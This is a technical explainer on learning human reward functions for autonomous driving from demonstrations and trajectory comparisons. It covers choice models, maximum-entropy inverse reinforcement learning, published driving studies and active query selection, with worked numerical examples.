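# Inferring human reward functions from choice data in autonomous driving

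## Rewards, features and the model of a choice

Reward inference means working out what a person values from what they do or choose. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to courses of action the person values more. In autonomous driving, these courses of action are short stretches of driving. A planner, the software that picks a car's next movements, can use the reward function to search for the stretch that scores highest. The methods come mostly from robotics and rest on a model of choice that psychologists, statisticians and economists had been using for decades.

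### Why avoiding crashes is not enough

A car on a slip road has to join a motorway as a van approaches in the near lane. The car can speed up and enter ahead of the van, slow down and enter behind it, or brake and wait until the lane is empty. None of these ends in a crash, so a rule against crashing gives the planner no reason to pick one over another. The rule also allows the car to stop at the end of the slip road and never join the motorway.

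*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) mentions autonomous cars that fail to change lanes because they do not predict that other drivers will slow down for them. Better predictions would fix that, but they would not show which safe merge a passenger wants.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list what a full objective might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside. A reward function must combine these into one number, and the right combination may differ between regions and stakeholders. Engineers who write such a function by hand often make mistakes. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving (training a controller by trial and error to collect reward) rewarded following rules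 of thumb about how to drive, and not only outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Ruling out the terrible reward functions still leaves more than one good candidate. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) sampled reward functions for a simulated car, threw out those that would, for instance, encourage it to crash, and kept 19 that they considered plausible. They then asked people to choose between trajectories, each optimal under one of the 19.

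### From a trajectory to a number

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions of a car and the cars around it over a few seconds. It contains many positions, speeds and steering angles, but a passenger cares about few of them individually, so researchers reduce it to features, each a single number computed from the trajectory. Bıyık's examples are average speed and the minimum distance to the closest car. Basu and colleagues used seven features: nearness to the lane centre, nearness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane, and a penalty for reversing.

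The weights are numbers that give the importance of each feature. In the simplest and most common form, the reward R of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features φ:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose a passenger's reward depends on two features, speed and closeness to the next car, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights w = (2, −1). The passenger likes speed, dislikes closeness, and gives speed twice as much weight. Merge A, ahead of the van, is fast and rather close, with features (0.9, 0.6). Merge B, behind the van, is slower and leaves more room, with features (0.6, 0.2). Then R(A) = 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and R(B) = 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the passenger values A slightly more.

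The weights set an exchange rate between features. Here, 0.1 more speed makes up for 0.2 more closeness at every speed and every distance. This is a strong assumption, since most people would stop giving up space for speed while the cars were still well apart. A linear reward also cannot represent a preference for a moderate amount of a feature, because if some is good, more is better. Bıyık encountered this problem with a robot that learned a kind of mini-golf, where the best shots under a linear reward always lay near the corners of the area the robot could reach.

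Designers can transform a feature so that a single weight expresses a preference for a middle value. For example, the lane feature of Basu and colleagues falls off exponentially with distance from the lane centre, so a positive weight on it favours staying in the middle. But staying near the lane centre is also one of the rules of thumb that Knox and colleagues object to in hand-written rewards, and learning the weights from people does not fix a questionable choice of features.

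### Two kinds of data, both of them choices

Researchers infer the weights mainly from demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, the person drives, and the researcher treats the trajectory as evidence of what the person values. In a comparison, the person looks at two trajectories, usually from the same starting position, and picks the better one. The set of trajectories shown is called the query.

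Comparisons are useful when people can't easily show their preferences by driving. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues write in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* that many people would find an aggressive manoeuvre, for example, hard to demonstrate, and that people also struggle to put a numerical reward on a trajectory. One comparison carries far less information than one demonstration, so many researchers let the algorithm pick its queries (active querying).

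Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that comparisons and demonstrations can both be modelled as choices from a set of trajectories. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two trajectories on the screen, while in a demonstration they choose from all the trajectories they could have driven. This second set is implicit and unobserved, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a researcher who gets it wrong may infer the wrong reward.

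*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) shows how that set can be filled in. It fits reward weights to 900 recorded instants from ten pairs of drivers. The planner's own software generated candidate trajectories for each instant, and the researchers treated what the driver actually did as a choice among them. They took a quarter of the instants from very low speeds, because the drivers were almost always cruising and weights fitted to cruising alone would not have penalized standing still. On pairs of drivers left out of the fit, the driver's real choice ranked at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance. That is a good score, but it only compares the driver's choice with the planner's candidates, not with everything a person might have done.

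### The choice formula

People don't always pick the option they value more. They misjudge distances and get bored, and sometimes two merges are nearly as good as each other. The usual remedy is a choice model, a formula that gives the probability of each answer for a given reward function:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

For the two merges, exp 1.2 is about 3.32 and exp 1.0 about 2.72, so the passenger chooses A with probability 3.32 / 6.04, or about 55%. This probability depends only on the difference in reward, which is 0.2 here. If both merges are equally near the edge of the road, that feature cancels, and the choice gives no information about the feature's weight. For a demonstration, the numerator has the same form, but the denominator sums over every trajectory the person could have driven.

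Inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the weights from the passenger's choices. Suppose a researcher considers w = (2, −1) and a more cautious w = (1, −2) equally likely. Under the cautious weights, A scores −0.3 and B scores 0.2, so the passenger would pick A only 38% of the time, compared with 55% under the first weights. If the passenger does pick A, the odds shift towards the first weights in the ratio 55 to 38, which raises their probability from 50% to 59%. Dozens of answers to well-chosen queries can move the estimate much further.

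In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, working on the statistics of paired comparisons, gave each item a positive score and set its probability of beating another item to its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Setting the score to exp R gives the formula above. R. Duncan Luce derived the general form in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

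Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains why this leads to an exponential. Suppose that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference in their rewards, and that options with higher rewards are more likely to be chosen. With a third option, C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, while the reward differences add. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials.

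The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies the axiom, so for pairwise comparisons researchers can use the exponential for convenience or choose another function. In part of the thesis, Bıyık uses the probit model, which adds normally distributed noise to the difference in reward and assumes the person picks the option that is then higher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes random-utility models, the wider family that includes probit, as a plausible alternative that marketing researchers often use.

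The axiom causes problems with larger sets of options. If the query gains a second merge ahead of the van that differs from A by a few centimetres and has the same reward, the formula raises the chance of a merge ahead of the van from 55% to 71%, although the passenger's taste has not changed. Pitis names such near-duplicates as the main way the axiom fails. This is a concern for work with demonstrations, because a person can drive any one merge in countless almost identical ways.

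Despite this, the formula is still in use. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it unchanged to pairs of driving trajectories that human annotators judge.

### Strong preferences or steady choosers

Doubling the weights to (4, −2) raises the rewards to 2.4 and 2.0, so the passenger now chooses A about 60% of the time. This makes the choice more reliable without changing the trade-off between speed and closeness.

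| Weights multiplied by | Difference in reward | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 11 | 2.2 | 90% |

Researchers often write this reliability as a separate number, the rationality coefficient β, and replace R in the formula with βR. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. But β and the weights enter the formula only as a product, so a passenger with weights (2, −1) and β = 2 chooses each option with the same probability as one with weights (4, −2) and β = 1. The choices therefore don't show whether a passenger cares a great deal or just chooses carefully. As Pitis puts it, choice data identify only the product of the two, and any claim about the right β is empty until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

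In practice, researchers either set β to 1, so that the length of w also reflects how consistent the choices are, or set the length of w to 1 and estimate β. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescaled the true reward until the average preference probability was 0.9, to make simulated choosers comparably noisy across different tasks.

The ambiguity is harmless for steering a car, because the merge that scores highest under w also scores highest under 2w. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even with unlimited data, which is harmless if they all lead to the same result in use. The ambiguity causes errors when someone compares the size of weights between two people, or between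 two states of one person, and reads bigger weights as stronger feelings.

A person's β can also vary with the questions they are asked. In a pilot study with a few users, Basu and colleagues first estimated each user's weights and then looked for the β that best explained the answers. It averaged 1.6 when users only compared trajectories, and 5.65 when they also said which feature had decided their choice. The absolute values depend on the scale of the weights, but the ratio, about three and a half, is meaningful if the weights were the same in both conditions. Users may have thought harder when they had to give a reason. Basu and colleagues also suggest that the pairs may have been easier to judge because their algorithm picked ones that differed in only a few features.

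### What the method takes for granted

Fitting weights in this way assumes that the features are known and are the right ones. None of the seven driving features above measures how hard the car brakes. If a passenger hates hard braking, their answers will still reflect that, and the fit must either treat those answers as noise or attribute them to another feature correlated with braking, perhaps speed.

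The exponential expresses the assumption of noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, that people choose better options more often, with probability growing exponentially in reward. Mistakes are then random, which, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains, excludes any systematic bias. If a person consistently overrates whatever happens in the last second of a clip, the fitted reward will include this habit as if it were something the person values. Adjusting β can help somewhat. In simulations with short-sighted choosers, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to the chooser substantially improved reward estimates from comparisons, though only over a limited range of short-sightedness.

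Learning from more than one answer requires assuming stationarity, meaning that the same reward function produced everything the person did or said. The probability of a hundred answers is the product of a hundred probabilities, all with the same weights w. If a driver is calm on some days and hurried on others (two modes, each with its own reward function), a single set of weights falls somewhere between the two, and the remaining variation looks like noise. Bıyık combines comparisons with demonstrations in most settings, but not when rewards change over time, because it is then unclear which reward produced a demonstration.

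The data must also express what the person wants from the car, and whether they do depends on what the person was doing or was asked. Basu and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people think they want a car that drives as they do but actually want a more defensive one, so a reward that fit their driving perfectly would give them the wrong car. The annotators in *The Ethical Decision Head* picked the more ethically appropriate trajectory, which may not be the one they would rather ride in, yet the formula is the same for both questions. Answers about a simulator can be stranger. One participant in Bıyık's driving task preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another would accept some collisions, as near misses, to keep up speed. Jeon and colleagues accept that for safety-critical systems such as cars, designers might need to limit in advance what the learned reward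 can become.

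## Inferring a reward from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, which in driving is usually a set of demonstrations. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of merging onto a motorway, where recordings from slip roads could reveal how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. A planner can then use the fitted weights on roads with no recordings.

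A simpler method, behaviour cloning, trains a controller to copy the recorded actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a turn at a junction to contrast the two methods. A cloned controller learns to turn right at that junction, while IRL estimates which features made the turn a good choice, and those features may also apply at other junctions.

### From control theory to driving styles

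*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal. Ng and Russell formulated the modern problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found a difficulty they called degeneracy, where many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. They addressed this by picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

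Driving was an early test case. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave it as an example of a task where people struggle to write down how to trade off different aims. They assumed the reward was linear in known features and looked for behaviour whose average features matched the expert's. Ge's lecture slides on their work, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list simulated highway driving among the applications.

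Real drivers are less consistent than simulated experts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a probabilistic version of the method for noisy, imperfect data and applied it to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. They described roads by features such as speed limit and number of lanes, so the fitted preferences also applied to streets a driver had never used. The model covered route choice but not steering or braking. In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used the maximum-entropy method to learn individual driving styles from trajectories.

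### Matching the driver's features

The maximum-entropy model gives every trajectory τ a probability:

P(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z

This is the choice formula for a demonstration. Its denominator Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp R over every trajectory the driver could have driven. Fitting the model means finding the weights w that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

With a linear reward, the logarithm of the probability is w·φ(τ) − log Z. When a researcher raises one weight slightly, the first term grows in proportion to that feature of the recorded trajectory. The second term, log Z, grows in proportion to the feature's average over all possible trajectories, each counted according to its current probability. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is the difference between the two:

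gradient = observed features − expected features

Suppose the driver can merge ahead of the van (A), merge behind it (B), or wait for an empty lane (C), which has speed 0.1 and closeness 0. Under the weights (2, −1), the probabilities of A, B and C are 46%, 37% and 17%, and the expected features are 0.65 for speed and 0.35 for closeness. If the driver took B, whose features are 0.6 and 0.2, the gradient is about (−0.05, −0.15), so the weight on speed should fall a little and the weight on closeness should become more negative. Adding the gradient to the weights gives (1.95, −1.15) and raises the probability of B from 37.4% to 38.3%.

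The researcher sums the gradient over all demonstrations, updates the weights, and repeats until the expected features match the observed ones. A linear reward makes this easy because the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. If B were the only demonstration, though, the weights would grow forever, since larger weights in the right proportions always make B more probable. Researchers usually penalize large weights to prevent this overfitting.

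The method is called maximum entropy because, of the many probability distributions over trajectories that would reproduce the drivers' average features, the one given by the exponential formula has the highest entropy. It is the most spread out and adds no preference beyond matching those averages.

### All the trajectories the driver could have driven

Computing Z exactly is infeasible for realistic driving. The planner in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) controls only a car's speed along a fixed lane, choosing one of five settings every half second for eight seconds. Even that gives 5¹⁶ possible trajectories, or about 150 billion. Real drivers also steer, and they can vary both speed and steering continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over a high-dimensional space. Z also changes whenever the weights change, so the researcher must recompute it at every step of the fit.

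One way to avoid this problem is to consider only trajectories near the recorded one. The Laplace approximation replaces the reward there with a quadratic function, which turns Z into an integral with a known formula. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) fitted a reward to lane changes this way in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*. The approximation works best if the driver's trajectory was close to the best among similar trajectories, and it largely ignores very different manoeuvres, such as going first at a junction where the driver yielded. Kuderer and colleagues instead searched for the single best trajectory under the current weights and used its features as the expected features, which requires a new search after every update.

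Sampling replaces the full set with a manageable number of candidate trajectories that start from the same situation as the recorded one:

Z ≈ exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂) + … + exp R(τ_K)

The features of the candidates don't depend on the weights, so a computer can calculate them once and reuse them throughout the fit. The result depends on which candidates the researcher includes. In the merging example, dropping C, the option to wait, raises the expected speed from 0.65 to 0.76. The gradient for the speed weight then goes from −0.05 to about −0.16, although the driver did the same thing. Without that option, choosing the slower of two merges is stronger evidence that the driver doesn't care much about speed.

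### Wu and colleagues: faster fitting at roundabouts

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, designed a sampler for this purpose. It generates collision-free paths, smooths them so that a real car could follow them, and adds several speed profiles to each path. Where two cars meet, it generates separate profiles for yielding and for going first. Wu and colleagues then resampled the candidates to cover the range of feature values evenly. Without this step, near-identical candidates would together get too much of the total probability, the same problem Pitis describes for near-duplicate options.

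The experiments used recordings from two American roundabouts. The first provided 113 trajectories of cars driving freely, 80 for fitting and 33 for testing. The second provided 233 pairs of cars in which one was merging in front of or behind the other, 150 for fitting and 83 for testing. The reward for free driving had four features: deviation from the speed limit, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The reward for merging also included two measures of closeness to the other car.

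The table compares their method with three others. Each distance is the average gap in metres between the human trajectory and the trajectory that scores highest under the fitted reward.

| Method | Free driving | Merging | Free driving at a new site | Minutes to fit, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Wu and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 60 |
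| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 1,800 |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 1.53 | 46.70 | 40 |

Sampling was the most accurate method in every column, but in free driving it beat the Laplace approximation by only two centimetres. Its clearest advantage was speed. It took six minutes, while the method that searches for the best trajectory again at every step took 30 hours. The neural network had no hand-picked features, and Wu and colleagues suggest that their training sets were too small for it.

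They also compared the likelihood of the human trajectories under each reward, and it was again highest under the one learned by sampling. That comparison somewhat favours their method, because they calculated the likelihood for all four rewards against candidates from their own sampler.

The fitted weights are harder to interpret than the distances. With the weight on forward acceleration fixed at 1, the weight on jerk was 0.363 for free driving and 0.007 for merging. Wu and colleagues conclude that people pay less attention to jerk when they interact with another car. But they had divided each feature by its largest value in the data, so a few very abrupt manoeuvres in one set of recordings could change the weight without any change in preference. The drivers and roundabouts also differed between the two cases. The weights are averages over everyone in the recordings, since Wu and colleagues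 did not distinguish between drivers and assumed that nobody's reward changed during a drive.

### Huang and colleagues: one reward per driver

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fitted a separate reward to each driver. The study used 100 cars picked at random from recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Half of them changed lanes. Each car was in view for about 50 to 70 seconds. Huang and colleagues cut each car's recording into 50 five-second clips, fitted the reward to 35 and tested it on the other 15.

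For each clip, Huang and colleagues generated about 30 candidate manoeuvres by combining up to three lanes with eleven target speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above. In their simulation, the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths unless the driver's car got in the way, when a standard car-following model made them brake. The features covered speed, comfort, the time gaps to the cars in front and behind, and how much the manoeuvre would make other cars brake. They set the collision weight to −10 by hand because this gave a more accurate model than learning the weight.

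Their main measure was the distance, after five seconds, between the human's position and the nearest of the three most probable candidates. It averaged 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres with one general reward fitted to 150 clips from 20 cars. A pair of conventional models for car-following and lane changes was off by 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity was off by 4.99 metres. These distances are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who considered only alternatives with the same destination as the human trajectory.

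The experiment probably overstates the advantage of the personal rewards. Fifty five-second clips taken from 70 seconds of driving must overlap, with neighbouring clips starting only about a second apart. Huang and colleagues divided the clips at random, so nearly every test clip shares some driving with the clips used to fit that driver's reward. The general reward did not benefit from this overlap for most of the 100 drivers. The comparison also favoured the fitted rewards over the conventional models, which produced one prediction per clip while the fitted rewards produced three.

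A smaller comparison supports the warning about candidates. When Huang and colleagues made the surrounding cars stick to their recorded paths, the personal rewards fitted the training clips slightly better, but their test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. The general reward's test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They suggest that when the surrounding cars can't react, some feasible manoeuvres look like crashes, which distorts the estimate of Z.

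Huang and colleagues assume that each driver's weights stay constant. They justify this by the simplicity of highway driving, where preferences "would not change too much over time", and list it as a limitation. The assumption is reasonable for a minute of highway traffic. The recordings contain only one short trip for each car, so they can't show whether the same person drives differently when late for work. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) make a similar assumption in *SocialTraj*, which uses maximum-entropy IRL to predict the movements of other drivers. They describe each driver by a single number, the balance between the driver's own reward and that of the people nearby, and assume that it is stable during a short interaction.

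### Why a good fit leaves the reward open

Likelihood measures how probable the recorded trajectory is among the candidates under the fitted reward. When Huang and colleagues fitted a personal reward to each driver, the driver's actual trajectory in a training clip typically had a probability of about 13%, compared with about 3% for guessing evenly among 30 candidates. Distance measures how close the predicted trajectory is to the real one. Both measures test prediction, and a reward can predict well in the recorded situations without being the driver's actual reward.

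Suppose that every recording comes from dense traffic, where going faster always means getting closer to the car in front, and that closeness is always half of speed. A driver with weights (2, −1) on speed and closeness then gets a reward of 1.5 times the speed. A driver with weights (1.5, 0), who doesn't care about closeness, gets the same reward, as does one with weights (1, 1), who enjoys it. All three behave identically in this traffic, so recording more of it would not help us tell them apart. Their behavior would differ on a nearly empty road, where the third driver would drive up behind the only other car.

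Huang and colleagues write that the maximum-entropy method can address this ambiguity, but the method cannot tell the three drivers above apart, because they share the same probability distribution over trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the ambiguity remains under three common models of how people choose, including the maximum-entropy one. They add that it matters when the car meets a new environment or new constraints, because rewards that fit the same recordings can then lead to different behaviour. Many existing methods pick one of these rewards. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with an average of the rewards instead, which is a sensible compromise when there is no other information, but the average may not be what the person values.

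These results apply to rewards that can take any value in any situation. A weighted sum of eight features is far more restricted, and if the features vary independently across the candidates, enough demonstrations can determine the weights. But this works only if the eight features include what the driver actually cares about. Samavi and colleagues added features to their lane-change reward that measure how erratically the neighbouring cars are moving. The average error fell by 1% to 14% on seven sets of test recordings, but each set contained only 8 to 40 lane changes, so the smaller gains may be noise.

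Researchers can check a reward-learning method in simulation, where they choose the true reward themselves, but in real driving the true reward is unknown. Knox and colleagues write that they see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and that blindly trusting the result is unacceptable where safety is at stake. They suggest that their sanity checks for hand-written rewards could provide a partial test.

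One way to check a reward is to see whether it scores a car that stays parked above one that crashes halfway to its destination, as anyone would. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test scored the crash higher. A second check is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. If arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −99, that rate is one crash in 100 trips. Under all nine rewards, driving would score higher than staying parked even if the car crashed more often than Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does.

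These rewards were written by hand, but learned rewards need the same check because ordinary recordings contain few or no crashes. Such data show that drivers avoid collisions but give little evidence of how bad a collision is compared with arriving late. The hand-set collision weight of −10 in the highway study fills this gap with a guess that happened to improve predictions.

### Tests on public roads

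Engineers can still test how a car drives with a learned reward, as Tomov and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional did on public roads in Las Vegas. Their planner, TreeIRL, runs a tree search that simulates many sequences of speed changes and keeps 100 promising trajectories. A neural network then scores these, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. They used the maximum-entropy formula to train the network on 1,360 hours of expert driving, treating the candidate closest to the human's trajectory as the correct choice.

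They compared it with three other planners. The first used the tree search without the learned score. The second, an earlier system called DriveIRL, used a learned score to choose from a fixed set of speed profiles. The third added a safety filter to DriveIRL. A safety driver sat in every car, ready to take over.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of discomfort |
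|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 2.4 |

Adding the learned score to the tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers and made the ride more comfortable. A similar score did much worse with DriveIRL's fixed menu of trajectories, because in many situations most of the options braked or accelerated too hard. The learned score is only part of TreeIRL's objective, because the tree search that supplies the candidates uses a separate reward whose weights engineers set by hand, including 10 for collisions and 0.05 for jerk. The recordings of human driving influence only the choice among trajectories that already scored well under those weights.

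TreeIRL's figure is based on about 15 takeovers, and the planner controlled only the car's speed as it followed the centre of the lane. Its lead was much smaller in 717 simulated scenarios, where it had front collisions in 3%, compared with 4% for the tree search alone and 5% for DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the safety drivers, who took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe. When they replayed the takeovers in simulation, they found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. They argue that takeovers are still informative because they reflect how safe a passenger would feel.

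## Inferring a reward from comparisons of trajectories

The three drivers with weights (2, −1), (1.5, 0) and (1, 1) behaved identically in dense traffic, so a researcher could not distinguish them using recordings of that traffic. In a comparison, the researcher chooses the trajectories and can show each driver two merges of equal speed, one with closeness 0.2 and the other with closeness 0.6. The drivers would pick the merge with more room (closeness 0.2) 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, respectively.

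With percentages this close, one answer is weak evidence, so the researcher has to combine many answers and avoid questions that would reveal little. Sadigh and colleagues developed a method for doing this in driving in 2017, and much of the later research builds on it.

### One answer at a time

The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before the passenger has compared any trajectories. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restricts the prior to weight vectors of length 1 or less, because doubling every weight doesn't change which option the passenger prefers.

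But the length of the weight vector still matters in the choice formula. The merges ahead of the van (A) and behind it (B) differ by 0.3 in speed and 0.4 in closeness, so weights of length 1 put their rewards at most 0.5 apart. The formula then never gives either merge more than a 62% chance, even for a passenger who would pick the same one every time. Limiting the length to 1 is reasonable only if the researcher scales the features so that typical differences are large enough.

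The computer then picks a query, records the answer, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer given w)

If the earlier candidates (2, −1) and (1, −2) start at 50% each, without the limit on length, the answer A gives products of 0.275 and 0.19. Dividing each by their sum gives 59% and 41%, which become the starting probabilities for the next query. That query might offer a choice between A and waiting for an empty lane (C), where A has a probability of 0.73 under (2, −1) and 0.40 under (1, −2). A second answer of A would raise the probability of (2, −1) from 59% to 73%, while an answer of C would lower it to 40%.

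In practice, weights can take any value, so the computer can't list all the candidates. Bıyık and Sadigh instead keep 1,000 sampled weight vectors, drawn by a random walk that visits probable weights more often. To speed up the sampling, they simplify the choice formula. Weights that agree with the answer keep their full probability, while weights that disagree lose more probability the larger the difference they give between the two rewards. With this simplification, the first answer in the example would raise the probability of (2, −1) to 62% instead of 59%.

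If we assume passengers never make mistakes, each answer cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out the side that conflicts with it. A single wrong answer then eliminates the true weights. The choice formula avoids this by only making the conflicting side less probable. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cuts but bases them on batches of answers to make the method robust to wrong ones.

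### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues choose queries by volume removal. The volume is the sum of the products in Bayes' rule before they are divided to make the probabilities add up to 100%. In the first update above, the sum fell from 1 to 0.46, so answer A removed a volume of 0.54. Answer B would have removed 0.46. In the version that Bıyık and Sadigh use, the computer picks the query for which the smaller of these two removed volumes is largest. Since the two always add up to 1, this is the query whose answer is closest to a coin toss under the current distribution.

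A good player of twenty questions similarly tries to split the remaining possibilities in half. A computer that plans only one question ahead is guaranteed to remove at least 99% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it can ask about 4.6 times as many questions. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not generate new ones.

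In 2019, however, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query can be optimal under the rule and still provide no information. If a query shows the same trajectory twice, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 50%. Either answer then removes half the volume, the most possible under the rule. But it halves the probability of every candidate equally, so the distribution is unchanged after the division. The guarantee doesn't help because it covers only the volume removed, not how close the estimate is to the true weights.

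According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best query usually stopped at a useful query before reaching the useless one, a pair of identical trajectories. Even when the trajectories differ, the rule can favour pairs that are hard to tell apart. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

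They propose using information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. It can be written as a difference:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

The first term is large when the answer is hard to predict from what the computer has learned so far. The second term is large when the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the passenger's weights, because the options are almost equally good. A good query has a large first term and a small second term, which happens when each candidate set of weights makes one answer very likely, but the likely answer differs between candidates.

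The three ways of joining the motorway show how the two rules differ. The table is for the case where the candidates (2, −1) and (1, −2) are equally likely.

| Query | Chance of the first option under (2, −1) | Chance under (1, −2) | Smaller volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 38% | 0.46 | 0.022 |
| A or C | 73% | 40% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| B or C | 69% | 52% | 0.39 | 0.021 |
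| A or a copy of A | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the copy first and the choice between A and B second. Information gain ranks the choice between A and C first, with nearly four times the gain of the next-best query, and the copy last. Even that gain is far below one bit, the most a choice between two options can provide, because neither candidate describes a very reliable chooser.

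### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including a driving task with one other car. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions, generated answers with the choice formula, and picked queries from a pool of 500,000. Finding the true weights took fewer questions with information gain on every task. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, where the simulated user chose the trajectory with the lower reward. In the driving task, the simulated users gave 3.5 wrong answers on average with information gain and 5.3 with volume removal.

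These simulated users followed the same formula that the rule uses to predict how hard a question is. Real people might find different questions hard, so Bıyık and colleagues also recruited 15 participants for the driving task and a ball-throwing task, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order. They rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, these questions also included significantly fewer pairs that participants said they could not tell apart, and participants preferred the trajectory planned with the reward learned from their answers to these questions.

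Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features by importance before they started, to encourage consistent answers. This is sensible for comparing two rules, but it probably makes people look more consistent than they would be without this preparation. The final question was also relative, so a participant could prefer one of the two trajectories and still not want to ride in either car.

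Another remedy for hard questions is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice, to the choice formula. With δ = 1 and weights (2, −1), the passenger at the slip road picks A 31% of the time, B 23%, and "about equal" 46%. This option improved volume removal, because a pair of identical trajectories was no longer the best query under that rule, but information gain still learned faster.

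It also gives a stopping rule. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the passenger's time, the computer should stop when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to justify asking it. With a threshold of 0.05 bits per question, "A or C?" would be worth asking in the example and "A or B?" would not.

### Ten questions at a time

The passenger has to wait while the computer searches for the best query and updates its samples, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate queries in batches of ten. The passenger answers all ten before the next update, which means the computer can't use the first answer to improve the second question. Learning therefore takes more questions but less time overall.

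The ten queries that are best individually would make a poor batch because they are often nearly identical. One method Bıyık and Sadigh propose starts with the 200 queries whose answers are most uncertain. It finds the two most similar queries, drops the one whose answer is less uncertain, and repeats until ten remain. The guarantee becomes ten times weaker in the number of questions because the proof pessimistically assumes that only one query in each batch is useful.

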